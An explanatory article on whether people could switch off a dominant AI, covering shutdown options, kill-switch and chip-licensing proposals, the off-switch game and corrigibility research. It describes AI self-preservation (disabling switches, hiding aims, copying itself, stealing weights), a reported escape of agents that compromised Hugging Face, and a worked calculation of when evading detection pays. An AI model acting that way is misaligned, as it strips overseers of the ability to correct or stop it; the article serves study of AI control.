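# Pulling the plug on a dominant machine intelligence, and living without machines afterwards

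## What pulling the plug would mean

Pulling the plug on an artificial intelligence (AI) system means stopping it by taking away its program, computers, network connection or electricity. People often offer this as the answer to the fear that an AI system might act against human interests and resist correction. It is usually a good answer for a single system on known machines. Whether it is a good answer is harder to judge when the system runs in many places, when nobody has noticed the trouble yet, or when hospitals, power companies and food suppliers rely on the machines that would be shut off.

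### Where an AI model runs

The worry concerns general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that can write, answer questions, produce software and operate a computer. The core of such a system is a model, which is a network of simple calculating units joined by connections of different strengths. During training, the developer feeds the network huge amounts of text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths when the network makes mistakes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, estimates that the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

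Training a model gives the developer a file of numbers, called the model weights. Anyone who has this file and enough computing hardware can run a copy of the model, which takes far less hardware than training it.

The file does nothing until an operator loads it into the memory of suitable chips. Most of these chips are in data centres, which are large buildings full of computers, with their own cooling, network links and heavy electricity supply. The operator can load the same file onto many groups of chips at once, so a popular model runs as many copies, often in several buildings. Cutting the power to one group stops the copy there. The other copies keep running and the file stays intact, so stopping a model and destroying it are separate jobs.

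A phone app usually sends the user's question to a model in a data centre and displays the answer. Closing the app ends that person's connection but leaves the model running. Other companies also connect their own products to the model through a programming interface, and their customers may never see its name. AI agents, which are models fitted with extra software for planning and using tools, can carry on with a long task on the server after the user has put the phone away. Some small models run on the phone itself, and closing the app does stop that copy.

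Shutting down a model depends as much on who holds its weights as on where the copies run. A developer that keeps the weights private can withdraw the model from its own servers. Other developers publish theirs, and anyone can download these "open-weight" models and run them at home or in a rented data centre. Hosting sites can remove the files, but Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall copies already stored elsewhere. They estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best private ones by less than a year. Private weights could also leak. The same survey found no confirmed public case of stolen model weights up to December 2025, but it cited researchers who doubted that AI data centres could hold off the most capable attackers.

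### Four plugs, three shutdowns

"The plug" can therefore refer to very different things, the smallest of which is a single program. MuleSoft, a branch of the software company Salesforce, developed Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account. It works by blocking the credentials the agent needs for its task, according to *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026).

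Pulling the plug could also mean cutting off a building. In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026), Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, says a local cut-off is probably "technically trivial" because somebody can unplug a cable. He calls doing the same across the world almost impossible. A wider shutdown could target the network that connects the building to everything else or the power grid that feeds it, but both also serve uses other than AI.

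In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Ross Gruetzemacher (2026) of Wichita State University gives the fullest list of the infrastructure an AI system would need: data centres, networks, power, production (the factories behind the hardware) and autonomous robots. He argues that an advanced system would need all five to function at global scale, but could keep running locally or regionally with only some of them. Each is a possible target for a shutdown. He sorts the possible responses into classes of rising severity, numbered 0 to 2, which roughly match three kinds of shutdown with very different consequences.

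| Shutdown | What people switch off | What keeps working | Nearest measures in Gruetzemacher's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI shutdown | AI systems | Other computers, networks and electricity | Isolating the system, automatic kill switches (class 0); denying it computing hardware (class 1) |
| Network shutdown | The internet, or large parts of it | Electricity, and machines that need no connection | Splitting up or shutting down networks (class 1) |
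| Power shutdown | Electricity to a facility, a region or the world | Only what has its own supply | Shutting down power and production (class 2) |

The match is inexact in one important way. Gruetzemacher puts denying computing hardware and shutting down networks in the same class because both would starve a dangerous system, but they would affect everyone else very differently. A town that loses its AI services still has card payments and telephones, provided these don't depend on AI, but it may lose them if the internet is shut down.

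The effects within the last row also depend on the size of the shutdown. Cutting the electricity to one data centre is a power shutdown, but it affects the public in the same way as an AI shutdown if the building hosts nothing else that people need. Cutting the electricity to a region stops water pumps and refrigerators as well as the chips. Gruetzemacher reserves his class 2 measures for cases in which the alternative is an existential outcome, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent, and he accepts that the shutdown itself would do catastrophic damage.

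None of the three shutdowns has to erase the system. Containment means stopping it from acting or spreading, and a contained system may still exist as a file on a disk. Gruetzemacher treats removing the remaining threat as a second step, which responders must finish before they restore what they cut. If they restore it too early, the system could start acting or spreading again.

### Losing control, and dominance

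Pulling the plug would be a response to loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as a situation in which nobody controls what one or more general-purpose AI systems do, and people could regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some find it implausible because they expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. Others think that even human extinction is a plausible result.

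People can lose control of an AI system in two ways. The first involves a misaligned system, one whose aims differ from those its makers or users intended. It may pursue its own aims by deceiving its overseers or copying itself elsewhere, and if it acts outside human control and works against attempts to stop it, it is a rogue AI. In the second, people hand over one decision after another until they can no longer manage without the system, even though no machine resists them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both in its definition of loss of control, whereas Bengio and colleagues concentrate on the first. The difficulty in shutting down a rogue AI is finding and reaching the machines. People who have drifted into dependence may know exactly where the machines are but rely on them too heavily to turn them off.

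Dominance goes further than escape. A machine intelligence would be dominant if it controlled resources and decisions that people could not take back by ordinary means, such as changing a password, cancelling a contract, going to court, voting or moving to another supplier. Intelligence alone would not make it dominant, because even a brilliant system controls nothing if it has no money, tools or connections. Handing decisions to a machine does not make it dominant either, as long as people can still take them back.

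*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026), an analysis of how AI-related failures might grow into catastrophes, describes a condition stronger than dominance: permanent human disempowerment. In this condition, humanity loses its influence over the long-term course of civilisation and every realistic way of regaining it, though people might go on living in comfort. On one path to it, each act of delegation is reasonable by itself, but together they weaken the institutions through which people could object. Officials might keep their formal authority throughout. Dominance as defined above is weaker because it rules out only the ordinary remedies. A large-scale shutdown is an extraordinary remedy, and it remains an open question whether one would still work against a dominant system.

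### What a shutdown needs in order to work

Sienicki and Sienicki accept that switching off a model on known infrastructure is a practical and effective safeguard. But they object that the simple version of the argument assumes somebody will notice the danger in time, be able to trace it to parts that people can reach, and be able to interrupt it without creating a greater hazard.

The condition about time can fail without anyone noticing. A test may miss behaviour that appears only once the system is in real use, and an AI system can make more decisions in an hour than its overseers can read. People do not always need to understand a problem fully before stopping the system, because an automatic limit can halt it at a warning sign while they work out what went wrong. But delay can do harm even when the switch works. Once other people or programs have acted on a harmful output, stopping its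 source prevents further damage but does not undo earlier damage.

The danger is easy to trace when it sits in one model on one set of servers. But if a model has been sending instructions to software at twenty companies, cutting it off only stops new instructions, and the software carries on with the old ones. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between stopping a component and stopping the process it is part of. Stopping a component stops the process only if the remaining components depend on it, or if people can interrupt those as well.

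The condition about greater hazards concerns everyone who relies on the system. An organisation may have the legal right to turn off its AI and the key to the server room, and still hesitate because it has no other way of doing the work. The decision is easier if it has retained staff skills, independent backups of data such as hospital records, and a manual fallback (the ability to run a service by hand after its automatic controls are lost). Backups of the dangerous program itself, however, can make it harder to stop, because people have to find every copy.

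Sienicki and Sienicki then express the capacity to intervene as a function of six factors: how well people can locate the process, observe it and isolate it, whether anyone has effective authority to act, how heavily important services depend on the system, and what independent fallback exists. They do not specify the form of the function, attach numbers to it or estimate how often any condition would fail. Their analysis is conceptual and can be used as a checklist for particular cases.

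The conditions also conflict with each other, as the three shutdowns show. Responders who know which servers host the system can cut off those servers and little else. If they know only that it is somewhere on a country's networks, they can compensate by cutting off more, but this harms more people who had nothing to do with it. Poor detection and tracing therefore push responders from an AI shutdown towards a network shutdown, and then towards a regional power shutdown, which carries the highest risk of causing a greater hazard.

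### How the question arose

The idea of keeping machines in check by cutting their power is almost as old as the electronic computer. The British mathematician Alan Turing raised it in *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), a radio talk broadcast on the BBC's Third Programme on 15 May, according to the archive record of the typescript. Turing thought it probable that somebody would eventually find a way to program a computer to behave like a brain. He added that if a machine could think, it might think more intelligently than people do, and he asked where that would leave them.

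In the next sentence, Turing said that even if people could keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would as a species feel greatly humbled. He did not argue whether this would work. He was discussing the blow to human pride, which he compared with the prospect of being overtaken by the pig or the rat. He called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote", and thought that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

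Nine years later the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), considered how anyone would recognise a strategic moment, a question Turing had left aside. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the common belief that people will always be able to interfere with the machines they make. His evidence included draughts-playing programs that learned from experience and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the person who had programmed them. He thought that as machines became more capable, the machine dominance foreseen by the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler was getting closer.

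Wiener's central argument, though, requires only that a machine be faster than its makers, not more intelligent. He compared the problem to a driver who sees a wall too late and hits it despite having working brakes. He also compared it to patients who have sound muscles but cannot stand because their limbs send back no sense of their position. When a machine handles its data at a pace people cannot match, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". His industrial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner can switch it off at any time, but might be bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

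The question became political in September 2026, after AI agents at OpenAI had escaped their intended controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hall reports that within about a week, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic resigned over existential risk, its chief executive Dario Amodei called for slower progress, and his rivals Elon Musk and Sam Altman backed the call. Hall also reports that a bill named the AI Kill Switch Act was already before a committee of the US Congress. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark then told the BBC that lawmakers might need to make kill switches mandatory and open to outside checks, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's Jack Clark*.

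## The view that people can always switch the machines off

An AI system runs on chips, and chips stop working without electricity. People who say that humans can always switch the machines off start from this fact. They can grant that a system might become far more intelligent than any person, because even a very intelligent program cannot run on a chip without power. In their view, people keep control of AI as long as they control its chips and electricity.

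Other sceptics are just as calm because they think AI systems will never try to dominate anyone, so nobody will need to pull the plug in an emergency. Some well-known people hold both opinions, but the two need different evidence, because even good reasons to expect harmless machines would not show that people could stop a harmful one.

### Electricity, cooling and chips

How quickly a data centre stops depends on which of its supplies is cut off. Without electricity the chips stop at once, unless the building has batteries or backup generators. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so if the cooling fails they slow down and then switch themselves off, usually within minutes. Chips, fans and power supplies wear out over the years, and somebody has to make and install new ones.

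A clever system could make these supplies last longer. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which tests AI models, considered what AI systems would do without people. At first they might fit more copies onto the same hardware by making their code more efficient or by condensing themselves into smaller models. They would still always need some hardware. Cotra expects that these improvements would eventually run out, and that further growth would take more chips, buildings and power stations.

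The largest systems are also hard to hide. A data centre that draws hundreds of megawatts, as much as a few hundred thousand homes, needs land, heavy transformers, a cooling plant and usually an agreement with a power company. The technicians who work there know where the breakers are.

Being sure that no other sites exist is harder. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommended that governments check whether rivals are keeping to an AI agreement by tracking chips instead of hunting for secret data centres, which may be difficult to detect. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run across many sites, so several smaller data centres can do the work of a large one. But the supply chain for AI chips is narrow enough to monitor. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras to make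 sure that none leave.

Governments could begin such inspections immediately if they agreed to let the inspectors in. A good register of chips would be a firmer basis for human control than the size of the buildings, but even a small gap in it could hide a copy, which needs much less hardware than a training run.

### From unplugging a cable to a permission signal

Vermeer, the RAND scientist, called a local cut-off "probably technically trivial" because whoever controls a building can stop what runs inside it. He also told Hall that local measures could be enough for the kinds of incident that had happened by September 2026. His other suggestions, which include isolating a system with existing cybersecurity tools, work only if the defenders know where the system is running.

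Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall about a switch that could avoid this difficulty. Manufacturers would build each data-centre chip to work only while it keeps receiving a regular message from the authorities, for example every minute.

An ordinary stop command fails if responders cannot find the machine, or if someone has disconnected it from the network. A chip that needs a permission signal to keep running would stop in both cases. Responders who did not know where a rogue AI was running could withhold permission from a whole class of chips and leave ordinary computers and the power grid on. Without that option, they might have to order a wider shutdown.

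Engineers could build the AI kill switch Nitzberg described, but he called it "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality". In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a similar scheme in which a chip would need a valid operating licence to run. Scribner reports that versions of the technology already exist, but that the think tank wanted them hardened against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries would also have to coordinate so that every leading chip had the mechanism.

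Chips already in use are a problem for any such scheme. Scher and Thiergart discuss a possible remedy, a tamper-resistant processor that engineers would attach to an existing chip to check or limit what it does. They think one version could be ready to fit after less than two years of design and testing. But a permission signal would create new risks. Someone who forged it could keep a dangerous system running, and blocking it could stop every chip that relied on it, including those in hospitals.

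### Why AI still needs people

Some defenders of human control rely less on the switch than on the work that keeps the machines going. Their argument has five steps:

1. An AI system keeps running only while someone supplies it with electricity and replaces the parts that fail.
2. People do this work, or operate the machines that do it. They mine the raw materials, make the chips, refuel the power stations and repair the cables.
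3. If an AI system killed or disabled these people, its supplies would fail and it would stop too.
4. A system with any lasting aim would therefore defeat itself by destroying humanity.
5. People can use this dependence to keep control, because they can refuse to do the work.

The second step is well supported. In another 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra points out that removing people from any major sector of the economy would still reduce its output to zero. Modern farms have far more machinery than medieval ones, but if nobody worked on them, the combine harvesters would sit idle and people would starve, as they would have in medieval times.

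Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND reached the third step by trying to describe how AI could cause human extinction, as he reports in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). They concluded that an AI system could succeed only if it adopted extinction as an objective, gained control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuaded people to help it and hid what it was doing, and kept operating without human support.

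The system would need to carry on without support because killing everyone is hard. Vermeer calculates that a disease with a death rate of 99.99 percent would leave more than 800,000 people alive. The system would have to pursue these survivors as society collapsed and power stations and repair services failed. He does not treat this difficulty as proof of safety, and thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

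The fourth step is less certain because it assumes that the system understands its situation and cares about its future. A system that was malfunctioning or pursuing a short-term goal might wreck its own supplies along with everyone else's. It would then stop, but too late to help the people it had harmed.

The fifth step has a larger gap, because people and machines depend on each other. In her farming example, Cotra estimates that giving up the machinery would probably cut yields by well over 90 percent. People who could ruin an AI system by refusing to work might also ruin themselves. A system that needs workers could also pay, deceive or threaten them, and Cotra finds it plausible that AI could take over the world while still relying on people for important physical tasks. The argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that an AI system would exterminate humanity soon, but a much weaker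 reason to think that people would stay in charge.

### When AI could sustain itself

The third step stops being true once machines can do all the necessary work. Cotra calls such machines self-sufficient AI, which she defines as a set of AI systems and physical equipment that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. To keep running, the systems would need robots to maintain the power stations, the buildings and the chips. To grow, they would need to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new data centres. They would also have to cope with shortages, pollution and rare events such as geomagnetic storms.

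Intelligence alone would not let an AI survive without people. If people still physically maintained the power plants when they died, the AI might struggle to build robots to replace them before the grid failed. Cotra wrote in January 2026 that AI systems clearly could not yet sustain themselves, but she thought they might be able to within five years and more likely than not within ten.

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, disagrees. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 discussion with Cotra, he gave AI less than a 10 percent chance of becoming self-sufficient within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he saw a 10 or 20 percent chance that it would never happen.

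Lee's main reason is that machines spread through the physical world more slowly than their early success suggests. Six years earlier he had watched small delivery robots bring lunch to people at a university and expected to see them everywhere soon. The company behind them has grown, but they are still not everywhere. Humanoid robots would be harder, because human hands have a fine sense of touch and human bodies can work for decades and repair themselves. Even after a good prototype, he would allow another 10 to 20 years to produce the 100 million or more cheap, reliable robots that he thinks could replace people.

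Cotra accepts that humanoid robots were not very useful at the time, but suspects that their software limits them more than their bodies do. If so, better AI could make existing designs much more useful. Factories were already producing thousands or tens of thousands of these robots. She also considers whether a highly intelligent system might do without humanoid robots by directing laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks such technology might take decades to develop.

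They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know which settings keep particular machines running. Cotra answers that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this work, since AI developers already want more chips than the factories can supply. A sufficiently capable system might also learn the missing skills by trial and error.

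Neither forecast is based on a measurement of the whole supply chain. Cotra would like someone to map which tasks people and robots do at each stage. Cotra and Lee would both watch the number of humanoid robots and the quality of their hands, and Lee would especially watch cost and ease of repair. They agree that AI still needs people.

If people had already lost control of an AI system, its dependence on human labour might give them little protection, because it would delay the danger without giving them a way to end it. The Existential Risk Observatory, in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, replied to Vermeer's study that such a system would not need to act quickly, because people would probably not regain control. The system could keep people alive and working until it no longer needed them.

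### Who holds the view

President Donald Trump stated the simple version of this view in September 2026. According to Scribner, he said of robots that people will "always have something to stop them", which he described as "a little gear".

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has offered a more technical version of this view. In a 2019 online debate, reproduced by the French site Parlons Futur, he answered the argument that a robot sent to fetch coffee would protect itself to finish the job. Once it has brought the coffee, LeCun wrote, that motive disappears and "You can turn it off." His reply works for an errand with a clear end but is less convincing for a system with a continuing task, such as running a power grid.

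The Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates supports this view more cautiously. He said in September 2026 that AI had not reached the point where systems "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down" (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). His claim was about the present, and it did not reassure him. He considers people who misuse AI the more imminent danger, and he thinks kill switches alone would not prevent their attacks because the authorities would also need records of how people were using the models (Osmonbekov, 2026, *'A billion deaths'*).

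Gates's claim has some expert support. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that the International AI Safety Report, the survey by Bengio and colleagues, judged current systems incapable of causing loss of control. To do so, they would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. But the survey came out before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and its judgement was not meant to cover all future systems.

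The psychologist Steven Pinker is prominent among those who do not expect AI to seek dominance. In Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), he objected that predictions of disaster project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He argued that intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal and does not determine what the goal is. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador gave an evolutionary version of the argument in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They wrote that AI never had to evolve, so it did not develop the survival instinct that leads animals to dominate others.

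In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun also called an AI takeover science fiction, according to 박's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (2026). He said that AI improves gradually across many fields, so an all-powerful system could not suddenly appear and rule humanity. Trump has taken this second position as well as the first, calling fears that AI could take over the world a "hoax" in a phone call to a live panel (Nair, *'Robots Will Not Be Taking Over'*).

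These arguments are about what AI systems will want or become, and they don't establish whether a switch would work if those predictions were wrong. Even if Pinker is right, an intelligent system with no lust for power could still cause trouble, because someone could give it a harmful goal, or a harmless one that it pursues in a harmful way.

Both LeCun and Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, blame the Hugging Face incident on poor engineering. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) quotes LeCun calling such incidents "totally preventable" and the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to hold the agents during tests, "leaky and horribly designed". Jordan told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that OpenAI had run "rather stupid experiments" that let the agents do whatever they wanted. If LeCun and Jordan are right,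 better engineering could prevent many escapes. But their criticism also makes it less certain that shutdown would be easy, since a company that builds leaky sandboxes may build unreliable off switches too.

### What has to be true for the switch to work

Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, thinks the image of a switch is misleading. Baker told Hall that AI belongs to a "web of interconnected technologies", and that boiling the problem down to a single kill switch is "reductive". Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, likewise describes a set of measures to stop, isolate or safely degrade a system, which depend on companies deciding beforehand how they will respond. Every machine in Baker's web still needs electricity, but it is a mistake to assume that one person could stop them all with one action.

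A local off switch is enough only if responders know where the system is running and no working copy exists elsewhere. A permission signal could relax both requirements, but only if every chip capable of running the system needed the signal to operate.

The people at the switch must also be willing to use it. Vermeer told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned", even where a switch is trivial to build, because a shutdown loses a company business and disrupts its operations. Nitzberg added that people might have to decide before they had all the information. According to Giella, the AI Kill Switch Act would deal with reluctant companies by letting the secretaries of homeland security and commerce and the director of national intelligence step in when an AI system is causing harm. In September 2026 the Senate blocked a separate bill that would have required developers to build in an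 emergency shutdown.

The argument from mutual dependence holds only if AI goes on needing human labour, and from too many people for anyone to bribe or coerce them all. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems. She told Lee that if the number fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough for a takeover. Lee doubts that it could fall so far while robots still needed help, because somebody has to be at each mine and each broken cable. But he thinks an AI system could in theory run a society through workers with cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace them.

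## The view that a capable system would not leave the switch in reach

Pinker, LeCun and Zador expect no struggle over the off switch because evolution never gave machines an instinct to survive. Many people who fear such a struggle agree that machines lack this instinct. But they think a machine indifferent to its own existence could still have a practical reason to keep running, because it can't finish a job once somebody turns it off.

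### Staying on as a means to an end

The American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this argument in 2008. Hastings-Woodhouse (2024), in *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?*, explains it by distinguishing terminal goals from instrumental ones. A terminal goal is what an agent ultimately wants, such as completing a marathon, and an instrumental goal is a step towards it, such as buying running shoes. Different terminal goals usually require different steps, but a few steps help with almost all of them. Omohundro called the pursuit of these steps "basic drives", and they include gathering resources, becoming more capable and resisting changes to one's goals. Survival is another, because an agent that no longer exists cannot pursue any goal.

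Four years later the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the idea into what is now known as instrumental convergence. He proposed that achieving certain aims would make an agent more likely to reach its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, a philosopher's critique of this literature, Thorstad (2026) explains how people apply this idea to the off switch. If survival helps achieve most goals, then agents with those goals are likely to pursue it, and avoiding shutdown is one way to survive.

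Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the argument famous with the example of a robot that fetches coffee. A sufficiently intelligent robot would understand that it will fail if somebody switches it off on the way, so it would have a reason to disable the switch before setting out. In Russell's words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* quotes a passage from Russell's book *Human Compatible* that extends the point to curing cancer and calculating the digits of pi. Russell expected AI systems to protect themselves in advance "given more or less any definite objective".

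The argument concerns capable systems in particular because they are more likely to disable the switch without being caught. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system has a 90 percent chance of finishing its task if nobody interferes, and a 10 percent chance of being switched off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its chance of finishing is 81 percent. Disabling the switch would raise that to 90 percent, but overseers who caught it trying would shut it down at once. If they would catch one attempt in five, an attempt lowers its chance of finishing to 72 percent, so leaving the switch alone is the better choice. If they would catch only one in twenty, an attempt raises the chance to 85.5 percent.

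The system has the same goal in both cases and differs only in its skill at avoiding notice. Good behaviour by a clumsy system is therefore weak evidence of how a more skilful one would behave, because the clumsy system may have had nothing to gain from misbehaving.

A system's drive to keep its goals unchanged makes the problem worse, because people often stop a system to correct it. Hastings-Woodhouse retells Omohundro's example of an agent that loves books and foresees that somebody may instruct it to burn them. It could protect its present goal by copying itself, making its hardware harder to tamper with, or pretending to accept the new instruction. Switching such a system off for an hour would threaten its goal if it expected to restart with a different one.

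### What makes a system hard to unplug

A system that has a reason to avoid shutdown can't avoid it without the means to do so. A flash flood has no motive, yet nobody can turn it off. Six properties make a system hard to stop, whether or not it is trying to keep going.

| Property | What goes wrong at the switch | Familiar example | Possible form in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid growth in power | People can reach the switch but have no time to use it | A flash flood | AI research that speeds up further AI research |
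| Imperceptibility | Nobody sees a reason to act | A coup that begins with a trusted officer | A model that conceals its aims |
| Robustness | No single cut is enough | The internet | Spare servers that take over when others lose power |
| Dependence | Stopping the system hurts the people who rely on it | A bank that is "too big to fail" | An AI service that thousands of companies build on |
| Defence | The system resists, or deters people from trying | An army | Hacking, or persuading people to protect it |
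| Expansion | The system spreads faster than people can remove it | An invasive weed | A program that copies itself to new computers |

A system does not need all six properties, because enough of any one could defeat the people trying to stop it. Each property can also reinforce the others. For example, a program that copies itself becomes more robust because the copies serve as backups.

Engineers deliberately build in some of these properties. They regard a single point of failure as a serious flaw in a large computer service, and they plan for someone pulling out a machine's power cable. Competition for customers also gives developers a reason to make their systems fast and useful, which encourages people to depend on them. That dependence is an obstacle to shutdown even when nobody doubts that shutdown would work. Developers have much less reason to build systems that hide their aims,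 defend themselves or spread without permission, but a goal-seeking system might have reasons of its own to acquire those properties. The self-preservation argument matters most for these properties.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts human extinction from superhuman AI, combine the obstacles into one story. Their *Can we just pull the plug?* (If Anyone Builds It) begins with the companies, which they say do not like to switch off a source of revenue. They write that when companies observed AI systems planning to steal their own weights, the companies dismissed each case on the grounds that the system was too incompetent to succeed or the test was too contrived to count.

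Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a system more intelligent than people would have a strong incentive to wait and hide its plans until it could escape. By the time its operators noticed, it might be running in the data centre of an uncooperative state, or as smaller, more efficient copies on stolen computers. They add that it would know its own weaknesses, including its need for electricity, better than people do, and would plan around them.

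This scenario is consistent with the physical facts about chips and power. It depends on the system recognising the threat of shutdown, preparing for it in secret and acting before anyone reaches for the switch. It would fail if the system's first serious attempts were clumsy enough for people to notice, as they might be if its abilities grew gradually. It would also fail if the system had no wish to avoid shutdown, and researchers have tried to work out when a system would lack that wish.

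### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, presents a small mathematical model of the problem. In it, a robot wants to do whatever is best for a particular person but is unsure what that is. The robot moves first. It can carry out its plan at once, disabling the switch if necessary; switch itself off; or tell the person what it intends to do and wait while she decides whether to let it continue or switch it off.

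Suppose the plan has a 60 percent chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. The robot can't tell which, but she can. Its three choices have these average values:

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting for a person who never makes a mistake is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she allows the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad.

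The robot therefore does best to leave the switch alone, even though nobody designed it to like being shut down. It aims for a good result for the person, and her decision gives it information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with a lightning strike, which would be just as likely to stop a good plan as a bad one, so a robot with these aims has a reason to protect itself from lightning but not from her.

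Real people make mistakes. Suppose the person misjudges a plan with probability *e*, stopping a good one or allowing a bad one. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e*, or 6 − 10*e*.

| Person's error rate | Value of waiting | Value of acting at once | Better choice for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | Wait |
| 0.2 | 4 | 2 | Wait |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2 | Either |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | Act |

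Waiting is better only while the person's error rate is below 0.4, which is the robot's chance of being wrong about the plan. The two numbers always match in this version of the game, where the possible gain equals the possible loss and the robot thinks its plan is more likely good than bad. The robot should therefore defer to a person only if she is less likely to be wrong than it is. If it were 99 percent sure of its plan, waiting would be better only if she erred in fewer than one in a hundred decisions.

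A robot that is certain of what a person wants gains nothing by waiting for her decision. If it knows that the plan is worth +10, acting at once and waiting for a faultless person are both worth 10, but waiting is worse if the person errs at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, for a robot with this certainty, waiting is a best choice only if the person is perfectly rational. They also give a case in which the robot should ignore the switch. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off button.

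Assuming that people err at a constant rate simplifies the arithmetic but describes human judgement crudely. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a subtler model, in which people seldom make mistakes when much is at stake and make more when little is. This strengthens the case for a system to defer to people on important decisions, provided they can recognise which decisions are important. They may be unable to when reviewing the work of a much more capable system.

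*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) describes a more realistic version of the game, in which a person communicates her preferences and the robot estimates them with a machine-learning model. If she is less than fully rational, the robot will still leave its switch alone only if it remains uncertain about her preferences. The paper therefore advises against learning methods that ignore uncertainty. But the robot is meant to learn what people want, and its uncertainty shrinks as it learns.

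The game also assumes that the robot is trying to help, so it offers no protection against a misaligned system. If a system wants something the person does not care about, it learns nothing about how to get it from her decision to press the switch, and waiting for her would only expose it to interruption. The game describes a machine that would accept a switch but does not show how to build one.

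### Machines that accept a shutdown, or seek it

According to Thorstad, Soares and several colleagues set four conditions in 2015 for such a machine, which they called corrigible. It tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, including shutdown buttons, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops.

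The philosopher Elliott Thornley has since proposed a narrower target. The system should shut down when somebody presses the button, neither prevent nor cause the button press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. The last condition makes the problem hard, because a machine that did nothing would satisfy the others.

Thornley proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy six assumptions will reliably interfere with its shutdown button whenever it prefers that the button be pressed or that it not be pressed. It will try to prevent the press if it expects to do better by staying on, and will press the button itself if it expects to do better by stopping. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering, not about tampering itself. Some ways around the theorem reject that assumption, so a developer might try to build a system that objects to tampering even when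 tampering would help.

Thorstad approaches the theorem with an example about his dog, which picks up something foul on a walk and wants to eat it, but drops it when asked. He explains this by distinguishing what the dog prefers in general from what it prefers when its owner has asked it to stop. An AI system might similarly prefer to continue its work in general but prefer to stop once an authorised person has asked. Dogs do not always drop things, however, and a developer would need to know that the system's preference would hold when much more was at stake.

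Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, considers a stranger design, in which the system's main goal is to shut itself down, and it does useful work only if it cannot. Engineers would put the system inside two nested sandboxes, with a simple off button between them. The inner sandbox would be just strong enough that only a dangerously capable system could get out. An ordinary system would stay inside and work, while a dangerously capable one would break out, press the button and stop.

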